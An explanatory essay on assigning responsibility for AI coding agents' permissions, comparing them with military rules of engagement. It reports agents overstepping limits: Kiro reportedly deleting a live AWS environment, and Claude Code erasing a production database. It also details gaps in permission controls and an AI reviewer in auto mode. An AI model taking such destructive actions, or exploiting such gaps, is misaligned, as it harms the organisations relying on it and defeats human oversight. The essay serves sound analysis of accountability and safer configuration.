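# Who Is Responsible When Deployers Configure an AI System's Permissions

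## What permissions and rules of engagement are, and what "responsible" means

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands on a computer or sending messages. Its permissions are the settings that determine whether it may take a given kind of action freely, only after asking a person, or not at all. The company that builds an agent chooses some of these settings, the organisation that uses it chooses others, and the person who gives it work can often change a few more. So when an agent does harm while staying within its permissions, each party can blame the others. Armed forces have long used a similar arrangement, called rules of engagement, in which a senior authority limits the use of force and people far away act within those limits.

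### The Kiro interruption of December 2025

In mid-December 2025, a product of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, stopped working for customers in part of mainland China. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that AWS engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make certain changes, and that Kiro had gone on to "delete and recreate the environment", the live set-up in which the service ran. The newspaper cited four people familiar with the matter and said the outage lasted 13 hours, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

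Amazon replied within a day that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It called the interruption brief, without giving its own figure for the length, and said it affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of its 39 geographic regions. Amazon said it had received no customer inquiries about the interruption, and it denied the newspaper's claim of a second such event. It neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment, as TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* observed. That claim therefore rests on anonymous sources, whom Amazon has contradicted on other points but not on this one.

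Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer involved had "broader permissions than expected". According to Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans*, Kiro's changes normally needed approval from two people, but AWS treated the agent as an extension of the engineer operating it and gave it the same permissions, so the change went through without that approval.

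Amazon built Kiro, deployed it on its own systems and employed the engineer who was using it, so there was no separate supplier or customer to share the blame. Amazon and its critics disagree about which of the company's roles failed. The case is useful because the roles can be considered separately from the corporate interests that usually accompany them.

### Developer, deployer and end user

The developer is the company that trains the AI model or builds the agent product, and that chooses its default settings. The deployer is the organisation that puts the system to use and sets the conditions under which it may act. The end user is the person who gives the agent its tasks and may change some of its settings.

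*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, made an early distinction between a model developer, a system deployer and a user. In its example of why responsibility is hard to assign, a user who does not live in Japan asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund. The developer could have made the model more reliable, the deployer could have required explicit approval before the agent acted, and the user could have declined to give purchasing power to a system known to make mistakes. Even the airline could have required a human's consent before taking the money. Since any of them could have prevented the loss, each can blame the others, and in the worst case the blame falls on a party that had no reasonable way to prevent it.

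They propose agreeing beforehand on what a prudent developer, deployer and user should each do, and then, after a harm, identifying who fell short. In their view, a party's role doesn't by itself determine its responsibility. If an agent makes medical diagnoses in a hospital, more of the responsibility may fall on the doctor using it, but it may shift to the company if the company sells the same agent to consumers as a personal diagnostic app.

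Their "system deployer" is somewhat different from the deployer defined above. It builds and runs the product around a model, writing the standing instructions, connecting the tools and supplying the interface. In their example of a scheduling assistant, OpenAI trained the model, OpenAI and the app's maker share the deployer's role, and the customer is the user. A firm that buys a finished agent and decides what its staff may do with it has no clear place in that scheme. Many firms now do this, which is a reason to count the app's maker among the developers and keep "deployer" for the buyer.

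Amazon's phrase "user error" looks odd once the user is distinguished from the deployer. The user is ordinarily the engineer at the keyboard, but the error Amazon described was a misconfigured role (in AWS, a named bundle of access rights that a person or program can take on). Deciding how much access a role carries is normally the work of whoever administers the systems, which is a deployer's job. The remedy Amazon singled out, mandatory peer review before anyone gets access to production (the live systems that customers depend on), is also a deployer's job. The engineer may have configured the role personally, which would make the label fit better, but Amazon did not say who configured it.

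Amazon came closer to naming both roles the following month, after outages on its shopping website and app. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's position that only one of the incidents had involved AI and that AI was not the cause. Amazon said its systems had let a "user error" in an engineering team spread further than it should have, so by its account the user made the error and the deployer's systems failed to contain it. Internal documents had at first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but according to CNBC someone deleted the reference before the meeting about the incidents.

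Permissions complicate the December case further, because two sets of them limit what an agent in Kiro's position can do. One set is in the agent software, the ordinary program that carries out the model's actions. According to Kiro's *Permissions*, a rule in the current version can allow an action silently, deny it or make Kiro ask first, and Amazon, an organisation's administrators and the user can each impose limits. The other set belongs to the account the agent works under. An agent that takes on an engineer's role gets all of that role's permissions.

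Amazon's explanation, which concerns the account, covers why a deletion would succeed once the agent attempted it, but not why nobody stopped the attempt. Amazon told CRN, for *AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, that Kiro by default "requests authorization before taking any action". If so, either an engineer accepted the request or somebody had switched the requests off, and Amazon has not said which.

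Amazon's documentation for the command-line version, dated a month before the incident, matches the company's description of the default, except that Kiro could read files without asking. In the desktop version as of August 2026, the standard mode applies file edits immediately and lets the user review them afterwards, according to Kiro's *Privacy and security*, though commands still need approval. Deleting a cloud environment would ordinarily take a command, so an approval request should probably have appeared in either version. It is not publicly known which version the engineers were using.

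### Rules of engagement

Rules of engagement (ROE) are directives from a competent authority on when, where and how military forces may use force or certain capabilities. The *Operational Law Handbook 2020* (2020), a text for military lawyers, reproduces the American definition, which covers the circumstances and limits under which US forces will begin or continue combat with other forces. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009), a reference text for any country, also covers where forces may position themselves and which capabilities they may use. ROE do not assign missions or give tactical instructions, which come from other orders. Similarly, an AI agent's permissions limit its actions, while the end user's request supplies the task.

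The most important similarity between ROE and an AI system's permissions is that the people who set the limits cannot foresee every situation. A government that authorises ROE cannot know what a patrol will meet, so it sets limits and leaves the choices within them to somebody on the spot. Cole and colleagues treat this as deliberate. They write that political leaders may explain their aims in plain language so that commanders can "respond appropriately as a situation develops", and that how to employ the approved rules is a matter for the commander's judgment. Similarly, an administrator who gives a coding agent access to a company's servers cannot list in advance every fault the agent will run into or every repair it might attempt, and an agent that could act only on such a list would be of little use.

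That is enough to make ROE a fair comparison. It also means that when an actor stays within the limits and the result is still bad, investigators in both fields have to ask whether the actor chose badly or somebody set the limits badly. In an army, though, the actor at the end of the chain is a person, who can give reasons and whom a court can punish. An agent can produce text that looks like reasons, but it cannot lose rank or pay damages, so the share of the blame a soldier would have carried has to go to somebody else or to nobody.

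### Four senses of "responsible"

Much of the argument over Kiro comes from people using "responsible" in different senses. The word may mean that a party caused a harm or that it had the task of preventing it. It may also mean that the party is answerable, with a duty to explain and justify what happened whether or not a penalty follows, or that it is liable, with a legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty.

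Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence", since "the same issue could occur with any developer tool or manual action". A person with the same access could have made the same mistake, as Gizmodo conceded before adding that no person did. But this doesn't show that the agent made no difference. If the Financial Times' sources are right, the interruption required both an over-broad role and an agent that chose deletion as its repair. The deletion would have failed under a narrower role, and the broad role had presumably caused no harm until the agent chose such a drastic repair. To show that the agent made no difference, Amazon would need some reason to think that an engineer facing the same fault would have been about as likely to delete the environment. It has offered none in public, and its critics have offered no evidence that an engineer would have been less likely to do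 so.

Amazon's phrase "user error, not AI" is easier to defend as a claim about whose task it was to prevent the harm. Access control exists to contain mistakes whatever their source. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, made a similar point to TechTarget, saying, "AI or not, that likely shouldn't have that much access without peer review." But this view shifts fault away from the engineer and towards Amazon as deployer. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable". Foreseeing them only required expecting that an agent with wide access would eventually misuse it, not predicting the particular repair Kiro would choose. Amazon's managers had also set a target for 80 per cent of developers to use AI for coding every week, and Engadget reported that they were tracking adoption closely. An employer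 that presses its staff to use a tool takes on more of the task of making it safe.

The test that Shavit and colleagues proposed, asking who departed from agreed practice, is hard to apply here because two compatible accounts of that practice place the failure with different people. Amazon made peer review for production access mandatory only after the interruption. If no such rule applied to the engineer in December, the engineer broke no rule by working without a reviewer, and the failure lies with whoever did not write one. If approval by two people was already normal, as the Financial Times' sources said, then somebody had allowed an exception for engineers with wider access, and that person's decision is the one to examine.

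Answerability fell on yet another party, Amazon as a company, which gave the public explanation. Neither the engineer nor whoever configured the role has had to give one publicly, but individuals may well have had to account for themselves in Amazon's internal Correction of Error process, in which staff review incidents together regardless of their effect on customers. A party can be answerable without having caused anything. For example, the head of a division owes an explanation for a system she has never touched, and she owes it even if the explanation turns out to be a good one.

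The published accounts mention no claims for compensation, and a lack of customer inquiries suggests that few people lost anything worth claiming. A customer who did have losses would have sought compensation from Amazon, which sold the service, and would have had little reason to care which of its employees or programs was at fault. What the law requires of each party is a separate question from who made the mistake. Shavit and colleagues hold that at least one person, company or other legal entity should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agent causes, because otherwise nobody has an incentive to prevent it. An AI system alone does not count as such an entity.

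Because Amazon held all three roles, most of these distinctions fell within one company. Suppose a bank had bought Kiro and one of its engineers had run it with overly broad permissions, with the same result. The causes would be the same, but limiting the permissions would now be the bank's job. The design of the agent's approval requests, and much of its tendency to choose drastic repairs, would remain with Amazon or whoever trained the model. The bank would owe its customers an explanation it might be unable to give without Amazon's help. Who paid would depend on the law and the contract between the two companies.

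The deployer and the end user can also be the same person. Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to update a website when the agent erased the live system and a database holding years of course data. Because of a small set-up mistake on a new laptop, the automation could not tell the live system from material that was safe to delete. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS support. He wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and that, by letting it make and carry out all the changes, he had removed the checks that should have prevented the deletion. According to Nolan, he accepted both the task and the duty to explain. Even so, whether an agent should delete a production database on the basis of a confused configuration is a question for the developer. Anthropic had not responded to a request for comment when the article appeared.

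Developers use the word "responsible" in their own way. In *Security considerations*, part of Kiro's command-line documentation from the month before the interruption, Amazon warned users not to turn off confirmation requests in production environments and added, "You are responsible for all actions performed by Kiro." The June 2026 version still included that sentence. If it means that users cause everything Kiro does, it is wrong whenever the agent does something its user neither asked for nor expected. The same page gives examples, such as a request to "clean up old files" that ends with the loss of important configuration files. If it means that users have the task of supervising Kiro, it is reasonable for an engineer who can see what the agent is about to do and has the authority to restrict it, but much less so for one whose employer chose the agent and set its access rights. Whether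 the sentence could also shift liability from the developer to the user depends on contract and statute.

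## How militaries write rules of engagement

Governments keep most real rules of engagement (ROE) secret, so outsiders get much of what they know about writing them from teaching texts. Cole and colleagues, four officers from Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States, spent three years on the *Sanremo Handbook*. Officers had been arriving at international courses knowing either very little about ROE or only a classified national set they could not share. The later *Newport Rules of Engagement Handbook* has the same stated purpose of helping users develop ROE for training, exercises, war games and operations.

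### From a mission to a set of rules

Cole and colleagues suggest that a headquarters set up an ROE planning cell led by operations staff, with legal advisers, policy advisers and specialists in land, air, sea, space or cyber operations joining as needed. The legal adviser works out the legal basis for the mission and whether it counts as an armed conflict, which affects how much force the law allows. The adviser then makes sure the draft fits the law and the policies of the countries taking part. Operations or planning staff usually write the text, though this varies between countries.

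The cell first lists the mission's tasks from the operation order, checks which ROE already apply, and then picks rules from a menu of numbered series. Series 10 covers individual self-defence, for instance, and series 23 covers warning shots. Every set of ROE must include rules on individual and unit self-defence, protecting other people, warnings and carrying weapons, even if the rule chosen is a ban. The cell then works through the series that suit the environment and the task, checks the rest of the menu for anything it missed, and writes new rules under spare numbers where the menu has no suitable rule. It also decides which rules to retain, meaning that a force may use them only once a named higher commander approves.

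Before seeking approval, the cell compares the draft with the list of tasks and corrects any shortfall. This check mainly catches rules that are too restrictive. A rule that permits more than any task requires would pass if it stayed within the limits set by higher authority. National authorities then approve the ROE, or the governing body of an international organisation approves them with national agreement.

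### One rule, before and after

Many rules on the menu contain the word "SPECIFY", which marks where drafters must add details such as a range, a weapon type or a nationality. Rule 24 B covers disabling fire, which is meant to stop a ship without sinking it. Cole and colleagues fill in this rule's details in a sample order for a fictional naval operation enforcing United Nations sanctions against a country called Alpha.

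| Where the rule appears | Text of rule 24 B |
|---|---|
| Menu | "Use of disabling fire to compel compliance with (SPECIFY instructions) is permitted." |
| Sample order | "Use of disabling fire to compel compliance with UNSCR XXXX is permitted." |

"UNSCR XXXX" stands for the number of a Security Council resolution. The order's drafters could instead have chosen rule 24 A, which bans disabling fire, or 24 C, which permits it without conditions. They also added a note reserving the rule for the operation's commander. The menu calls for instructions, but the order cites only a resolution, so a ship's captain has to know what that resolution requires.

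The order also contains rule 20 C, which permits force, including deadly force, to accomplish the mission. Cole and colleagues explain that permission to use deadly force covers every lesser degree of force that the law allows. A captain could therefore argue that 20 C already permitted disabling fire without the commander's approval. It is more natural to read the specific rule as limiting the general one, since otherwise the note would have no effect, but nothing in the order confirms that reading. If the captain fired without approval and killed a sailor, the captain and the drafters could each blame the other with some justification.

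Soldiers usually get only a card that summarises the rules on using force. If the card misstates the ROE, a soldier who follows it breaks them because of someone else's mistake. The sample card for self-defence tells a soldier to give a warning if there is time, fire only aimed shots, use no more force than the threat requires and take care not to injure anyone else. *Rules of Engagement*, the chapter on the subject in the *Operational Law Handbook 2020*, recommends short sentences with one idea in each. If the rules change, it suggests printing the new cards in a different colour, then collecting and destroying the old ones. It also warns that soldiers won't be able to consult a card in a crisis, so they have to learn the rules in training.

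### What the rules leave out

If the operation order tells a group of warships to stop smugglers, the ROE determine whether the ships may fire warning shots or board a ship by force, and the captains decide how to approach. The American chapter advises drafters to keep tactics out of ROE because including them would limit a commander's flexibility, and to put weapon-safety steps in a unit's standing procedures. An investigator who read only the ROE would therefore miss much of what the people involved had orders to do.

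Law, policy and the mission each limit what rules of engagement may permit. The law of armed conflict forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, and no policy can authorise one. Policy can be stricter than the law. For example, a commander may ban any attack in which harm to civilians or their property is foreseeable, even if the harm would not be excessive. The mission can add further limits, as when American units on a training exercise abroad may use force only to defend themselves.

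Allies often have different rules for the same job. A sample chart by Cole and colleagues lists four countries in one naval operation. One country is not allowed to fire even warning shots. Only one may board a ship against opposition, and only if the threat of resistance is low. Cole and colleagues prefer that allies negotiate these differences rather than settle for the lowest common denominator, and they want any remaining differences to be shared with the whole force whenever feasible.

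### When the rules are silent

No menu of rules covers every action, so ROE need a default for those they do not mention. Cole and colleagues chose a restrictive one, under which commanders must assume they have no authority beyond self-defence for any action the ROE do not address.

The US Standing Rules of Engagement, which date from 2005 and apply mainly to operations abroad, are permissive by default. A commander may generally use any available lawful weapon or tactic unless a measure restricts it. However, some weapons and tactics may not be used without approval from the Secretary of Defense or a combatant commander, the officer in charge of a major command such as the one for the Middle East. The companion rules for most military work inside the United States are restrictive throughout, and any weapon or tactic they do not approve needs the Secretary's permission. Cole and colleagues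 make permissive exceptions, so under their method a ship needs no rule to exercise its ordinary rights of navigation.

The choice of default affects who looks at fault when something goes wrong that the rules did not cover.

| Default | The commander acts and harm follows | The commander holds back and harm follows |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictive | The commander acted without authority | The drafters left out a permission, or the commander failed to ask for it |
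| Permissive | The drafters left out a limit, or the commander used a lawful power badly | The commander had the authority and did not use it |

These defaults are only starting points. The law applies under either one, so a commander who attacks civilians cannot argue in defense that the ROE did not mention them. ROE are lawful commands in some countries and only guidance in others, as Cole and colleagues note, so the seriousness of breaking them also varies. Still, a restrictive default makes it easier to blame the person who acted, and a permissive one draws more attention to the people who wrote the rules.

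A missing rule can also be an oversight. The sample order against Alpha has no rule on warnings or on carrying weapons, although Cole and colleagues make rules on both compulsory. On a strict reading, sailors could use deadly force to accomplish the mission but had no authority to carry weapons for that purpose. No sensible commander would read the order that way, and it would be unfair to blame a boarding party for being armed. So even under a restrictive default, people fill some gaps with common sense, and disputes are more likely where two sensible people would fill a gap differently.

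A restrictive default also gives little protection if one of the written permissions is very broad. A role as broad as the one Amazon blamed for the Kiro interruption lets an agent delete a live environment without anyone having to decide that it may. Whoever set up the role is in much the same position as someone who wrote permissive ROE and failed to add a limit.

### Why the commander is responsible for the rules

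Military lawyers do much of the work on American rules of engagement (ROE), but according to *Rules of Engagement*, "commanders are ultimately responsible for the ROE" because the rules combine law with political aims and the limits of a particular mission. Lawyers have no special authority over those aims or limits. The head of operations runs the planning cell with the lawyer's help, and the commander is responsible for training the unit in the rules.

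In practice lawyers may do more of the writing than this suggests. In the Lieber Institute's *Rules of Engagement as a Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Tobias Vestner of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy says that legal advisers usually write and manage ROE. According to the American chapter, commanders often have a lawyer draft a request for extra rules, but the lawyer cannot do it alone.

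There is good reason to keep responsibility with the commander even if a lawyer wrote every word, because only the commander can reject the draft, change it or issue it as an order. If responsibility went to whoever wrote the rules, a commander could avoid it by delegating the writing. The lawyer should still be answerable for the advice, and a commander who followed mistaken legal advice has a better excuse than one who ignored sound advice.

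### The complaint that rules are too tight

Chris De Cock, formerly the senior military legal adviser at the European Union's military headquarters, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Rules of Engagement in Large-Scale Combat Operations* (2024) that planners have applied peacetime rules in war. Soldiers in peacetime operations may use only the minimum force needed to deal with a threat, while in an armed conflict they may attack enemy fighters because they are enemy fighters. He thinks rules of engagement that mix these standards impose limits the law does not require, obstruct missions and leave soldiers unsure when they may fire.

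De Cock cites a March 2003 incident at a checkpoint south of Basra, Iraq, where British soldiers shot dead an Iraqi who had been throwing rocks and accidentally killed their own commander as well. Prosecutors brought no charges. The Attorney General explained that, on the soldiers' evidence, they had acted to defend the commander. De Cock considers this the wrong test, because in a war the question was whether the Iraqi was a combatant or a civilian taking part in the fighting. The case is good evidence of confusion about the law, but it does little to show that tight rules obstruct missions, since the soldiers did fire. De Cock's test might even have been harder for them to meet if throwing rocks did not count as taking part.

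For large-scale war, De Cock would keep a single rule authorising attacks on declared hostile forces and put any other limits in the operation plan. A government could still forbid strikes that the law allows, so his proposal would do more to move the limits than to reduce their number.

Pete Hegseth, the US Defense Secretary, made a blunter complaint in September 2025, when he told generals and admirals that American forces "don't fight with stupid rules of engagement" and promised "maximum lethality and authority for warfighters". *Hegseth’s 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do* (2026) says he may only have meant that lawyers should not make the rules paralysing, but that the phrase implies constraints themselves are the problem. Such arguments are common under American administrations of both parties, as RUSI's *Not Business as Usual* points out, and can be healthy.

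Just Security's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth’s War with the Rules of Engagement* replies that ROE "are not handcuffs". It says they convey the government's aims to people who will never meet the officials who set them, and that a soldier who follows well-drafted ROE will also be obeying the law. The article adds that an operation works better when the public and other countries regard it as legitimate. It concedes that protecting civilians and prisoners can slow an advance or expose troops to greater risk. On that view, the disagreement is over whether the limits are worth the delay and risk. Neither side offers figures for how often tight rules have made a mission fail or loose ones have lost a country support.

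### American policy in 2025 and 2026

In February 2025 Hegseth signed a directive that eased limits on airstrikes and special operations raids outside conventional battlefields. It also widened the range of people American forces could target, according to CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes*. Lamothe's *Pentagon relaxes rules on airstrikes, raids, officials say* reported that commanders could now carry out some operations without high-level approval. An official told Military Times that military leaders thought the previous administration had been too involved in approving strikes, and that this slowed attacks on targets that might soon move (*Trump administration eases restrictions on military airstrikes*, Air Force Times, 2025).

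The directive changed both whom forces could attack and who had to approve an attack. When approval moves down the chain of command, the person who approved a strike that kills civilians is more likely to be a commander in the region than an official in Washington. The official is still responsible for delegating the decision, but that is easier to overlook because the official did not name a particular target when delegating.

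The Department of Defense's 2026 *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*, which covers drones over domestic military sites, also moved discretion to commanders. It promises them "more decision-making space" and gives them 60 days to write procedures for their own installations. Commanders therefore have more freedom in responding to a drone and also write more of the rules by which others will judge them.

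In March 2026 Hegseth promised that "no stupid rules of engagement" would apply to the operation against Iran. On the same day Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary’s Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) criticised him for removing senior military lawyers, replacing the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force, and abolishing teams that worked to limit harm to civilians. Commanders remain just as responsible for the rules of engagement, but they may get less independent advice when they write them, depending on how the new lawyers do the job.

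Other signals from the American military were more mixed. Breaking Defense's *In memo to CENTCOM commanders, Cooper warns of duty to protect civilians* (2026) describes a June message in which Admiral Cooper, who leads US forces in the Middle East, reminded his commanders of their duty to protect civilians. His spokesman called it a general reminder. *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026) reports that in September the United States sent no delegation to allied talks on protecting civilians in combat, an effort it had helped to found.

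### Rules of engagement for military AI

Vestner proposes that armed forces use ROE to regulate their own AI systems. In his view, rules for military AI must account for ethics and politics as well as law, vary by use, and change as an operation develops, and ROE can already do all of this. They could allow operators to use a system only in a certain area or for listed tasks. They could require a person to control the system directly or only to supervise it, and set times for checking on it. They could also require the operator to refer a decision to a superior if the system met a situation it hadn't been tested for, and specify when a system that has learned something new needs another legal review.

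Most of these rules would bind people, and the existing drafting method suits them well. A planning cell could fill in an area or a list of tasks much as it fills in rule 24 B. Vestner also suggests requiring the system to flag unexpected events to its operator, which is harder to achieve by order. Someone has to build a system that can recognise such events, and if the system misses one, the operator who received no warning may have broken no rule. The company that built the system is usually outside the chain of command, so it has no duties under the ROE.

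In November 2024 the Asser Institute, a centre for international law in The Hague, held a workshop on whether rules of engagement (ROE) could adapt to AI and how to turn technical details into instructions that people can act on. According to the institute's *Can Rules of Engagement and military directives effectively control military AI?* (2025), ROE "remain fundamental", but the complexity of AI calls for a more tailored approach. The participants, led by Jonathan Kwik and colleagues, recommended context-specific guidance, thorough risk assessments, clear instructions and continuing operator training.

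Clear instructions may be the hardest of these to supply. Vestner wants rules for military AI to cover how much error is acceptable, but a commander cannot sensibly set that limit without knowing how often the system errs in the conditions of the mission. The planning cell that Cole and colleagues describe has experts in fields ranging from land warfare to cyberspace, but none whose job is to know the system's error rate. That figure would probably have to come from the developer or from the armed forces' own tests.

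## How an AI agent's permissions are set, layer by layer

Suppose an engineer at a bank asks a coding agent to repair a monthly report that has stopped working. The agent finds errors in a cloud database called "reports" and settles on deleting the database and building a new one. It proposes this command:

```
aws rds delete-db-instance --db-instance-identifier reports --skip-final-snapshot
```

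The `aws` program controls Amazon's cloud services, `rds` is the service that hosts databases, and the last option skips the backup Amazon would otherwise make before deleting. Seven layers of control apply to this command. The model's training, the developer's usage policy and the instructions the model receives affect what the agent tries and what the developer's customers have agreed to. The agent software's permissions, the bank's managed settings, the engineer's own settings and the cloud account's access rights can stop the command even if the model tries to run it.

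### The model's training

The developer controls the tendencies a model gets from training, such as a preference for reversible repairs. A well-trained model might never propose the deletion. Outsiders can read what the developer was aiming for and test how the model behaves, but the bank cannot inspect the model to find out when it will delete a database.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, acknowledges that model behaviour alone cannot deal with every risk. Deleting a database is one example. Engineers often do it legitimately, for instance to clear away test copies, so a developer could not sensibly train a model to refuse every such request. The developer has to rely on the model to judge whether a particular database matters, and the model may have little information to judge by. The automation in Alexey Grigorev's case could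 not tell his live system from material that was safe to delete.

### The developer's usage policy

A usage policy lists what customers may and may not do with a model. The developer writes and publishes it, and customers accept it as part of their contract. The developer can suspend a customer who breaks the policy, but the policy does not check commands before they run. A bank that accidentally deletes its own database has usually not broken the policy.

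The usage policy matters more in later disputes about fault. Anthropic's constitution, the January 2026 document describing how its Claude models should think and behave, states that companies building on Claude take on responsibility for appropriate use within their own products when they accept Anthropic's usage policies. This is the developer's view, and a customer might see it differently.

### Instructions, and how the model ranks them

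The model also receives written instructions from several parties. The developer supplies some with the product, the bank may add standing notes about its systems, and the engineer types a request. In Claude Code, the notes usually go in a file called CLAUDE.md. Anthropic explains that such instructions "shape what Claude tries to do" but do not change what the software allows. A line in the file telling the agent never to delete a database makes deletion less likely but does not block it.

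A model needs a way to rank conflicting instructions. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should give the most trust to Anthropic, then to "operators" (the businesses that build on Claude), and then to users. Claude should treat an operator's instructions roughly like those of a fairly trusted employer. The order isn't strict, because users keep some protections that no operator can remove, and an operator who asks for something clearly harmful loses trust.

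OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that every policy and instruction has an authority level, and that when two conflict, the model should follow the "letter and spirit" of the higher one. *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*, a reference page from the University of California, San Francisco, lists the levels as root, system, developer and user, and links to the version of the *Model Spec* dated 18 December 2025. A "developer" here is a customer who builds an application on OpenAI's models, and so may well be the deployer in a dispute about an agent's permissions. Developers and users cannot override root or system rules, most of which are prohibitions, but they can change the defaults below them. For example, the default policy is against abuse, but a user who asks for a comic insult should generally get one.

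Both companies therefore give themselves the most authority, followed by the business customer and then the person typing. If the bank had forbidden deletions and the engineer had typed "do whatever it takes", the bank's rule would prevail under either ranking. If the bank had written nothing, the rankings would be of little help, because it's unclear from a vague request to fix a report whether deletion is acceptable.

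A ranking of instructions also depends on the model knowing whose instruction it is reading. A bank may keep its rules for the agent in a project file that its engineers can edit, and the model then cannot reliably tell the employer's words from the employee's. If the model ignored a clear ban, the developer would have to explain why its training failed, but the bank would have relied on a written request to protect a database when it could have used an enforced rule.

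### Rules that the software enforces

The model cannot run a command by itself. It produces a request to use a tool, and the agent software decides whether to carry it out. Anthropic writes, "Permission rules are enforced by Claude Code, not by the model."

Claude Code's rules, like Kiro's, can allow an action, deny it or make the software ask the user first. The software checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and acts on the first match. A narrow rule has no priority over a broad one. Under Cole and colleagues' sample naval order, a captain could argue about whether a specific rule on disabling fire limited a general permission to use force. Claude Code's fixed sequence prevents that argument, but it can produce results that whoever wrote the rules did not want.

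Here is a small configuration that the bank might write. "Bash" is the tool the agent uses to run commands, and an asterisk stands for any text. Terraform is a program that creates and deletes cloud resources according to a written description.

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny":  ["Bash(aws rds *)"],
    "ask":   ["Bash(terraform apply *)"],
    "allow": ["Bash(aws rds describe-db-instances *)",
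              "Bash(terraform *)"]
  }
}
```

| Command the agent proposes | Rules that match | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `aws rds delete-db-instance --db-instance-identifier reports --skip-final-snapshot` | Deny | Blocked |
| `aws rds describe-db-instances` | Deny and allow | Blocked |
| `terraform destroy -auto-approve` | Allow | Runs without a prompt |

The second command only lists the bank's databases. Whoever wrote the allow rule for it presumably wanted an exception to the ban, but an allow rule cannot create one, so the agent can't list them. Denying only the `delete-db-instance` command would fix this but leave other harmful `aws rds` commands unblocked.

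The third result is much worse. If the bank manages the database with Terraform, this command deletes it along with everything else in the same description. The person who wrote the rule required approval for `terraform apply`, which makes changes, but allowed every other Terraform command, probably to spare the engineers interruptions. Claude Code would be following its configuration exactly, so the fault would lie mainly with that person and anyone responsible for checking the rule.

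An engineer can type `/permissions` to see all the rules and the file each one comes from. The model receives less information about them. A rule that denies an entire tool removes that tool from the information the model receives, whereas a deny rule like `Bash(aws rds *)` leaves the tool in place and blocks matching commands when the agent attempts them. On a machine with neither managed settings nor a login from one of Anthropic's plans for organisations, a "mod", an add-on the user installs, can approve an action that a deny rule would have blocked.

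### When no rule matches

If the bank has written no rule about `aws`, the result depends on the permission mode, which sets how Claude Code treats actions that no rule covers. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before running the deletion. In `dontAsk` mode, it refuses anything that would otherwise need a prompt. In `bypassPermissions` mode, it runs nearly everything, although Anthropic notes that deny rules still apply.

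These modes correspond fairly well to the defaults in rules of engagement. `dontAsk` resembles a restrictive default, which forbids any action the rules don't mention, and `bypassPermissions` resembles a permissive one. Manual mode differs from both by referring the question to a person. In a military force, a retained rule similarly refers the decision to a person, but that person is a named higher commander, whereas the approval prompt goes to the engineer who gave the agent the task.

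Anthropic sets the default mode for new sessions. In recent versions, the default in a terminal or the VS Code editor is auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews actions in place of the user. The reviewing model's default instructions include blocking the deletion of a database that the agent did not create in the session, unless the user named it. So the bank's database would probably survive on the default settings, provided the reviewing model recognised the danger. Auto mode falls between the two kinds of control because a model decides whether to block an action and software enforces the decision.

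A company can also build its own agent on Anthropic's software, which Anthropic says checks permissions in six steps: custom checks called hooks, deny rules, ask rules, the permission mode, allow rules, and finally a function that the company writes to decide whatever remains. If the company allows only the file-reading tool but also turns on `bypassPermissions`, the software approves commands and file edits too, because it applies the mode before it reaches the allow rules. The "allowed tools" list covers only what the agent may use without asking, although the name suggests it covers everything the agent may use. Anthropic warns about this combination, so a company that deployed it would have trouble blaming the software. Still, a less misleading name would probably prevent more of these mistakes than a warning does.

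### Managed settings and the user's own settings

Managed settings are empty until the bank's administrators write them. Administrators can install them on every engineer's machine. They use the same rules as ordinary settings, but engineers cannot override them in their own files or with options typed when starting the program. Administrators can forbid `bypassPermissions` and auto mode, or make their own permission rules the only ones that apply.

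An engineer's own settings can add rules, including stricter ones, and choose a starting mode within the limits the bank has set. Engineers often add rules without opening a settings file. When Claude Code asks permission to run a command, an engineer in a hurry can answer "Yes, and don't ask again", which saves an allow rule for future sessions anywhere in the same code repository.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, may also suggest the wording of the new rule. OpenAI's *Rules* advises users to check the suggestion carefully before accepting it. It is strange for the first draft of a permission to come from the system it is supposed to limit. An engineer who accepts a suggested rule is in a similar position to a military commander, who is responsible for rules on the use of force even if a lawyer wrote them. But unlike the lawyer, Codex will itself act under the rule it drafted.

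Managed settings apply to everyone, but a rule an engineer saves may exist only on their laptop. Unless the bank checks, it may not know how much the permissions in use differ from the ones it first approved. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* recommends that administrators compare the two from time to time.

### How Codex divides the same work

Codex relies more on the operating system. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two controls. A sandbox mode limits what commands can do, such as which folders they can write to and whether they can use the network. An approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask for approval. In the usual set-up for a project under version control, Codex can edit files and run commands inside the project folder, has no network access, and asks before going beyond those limits.

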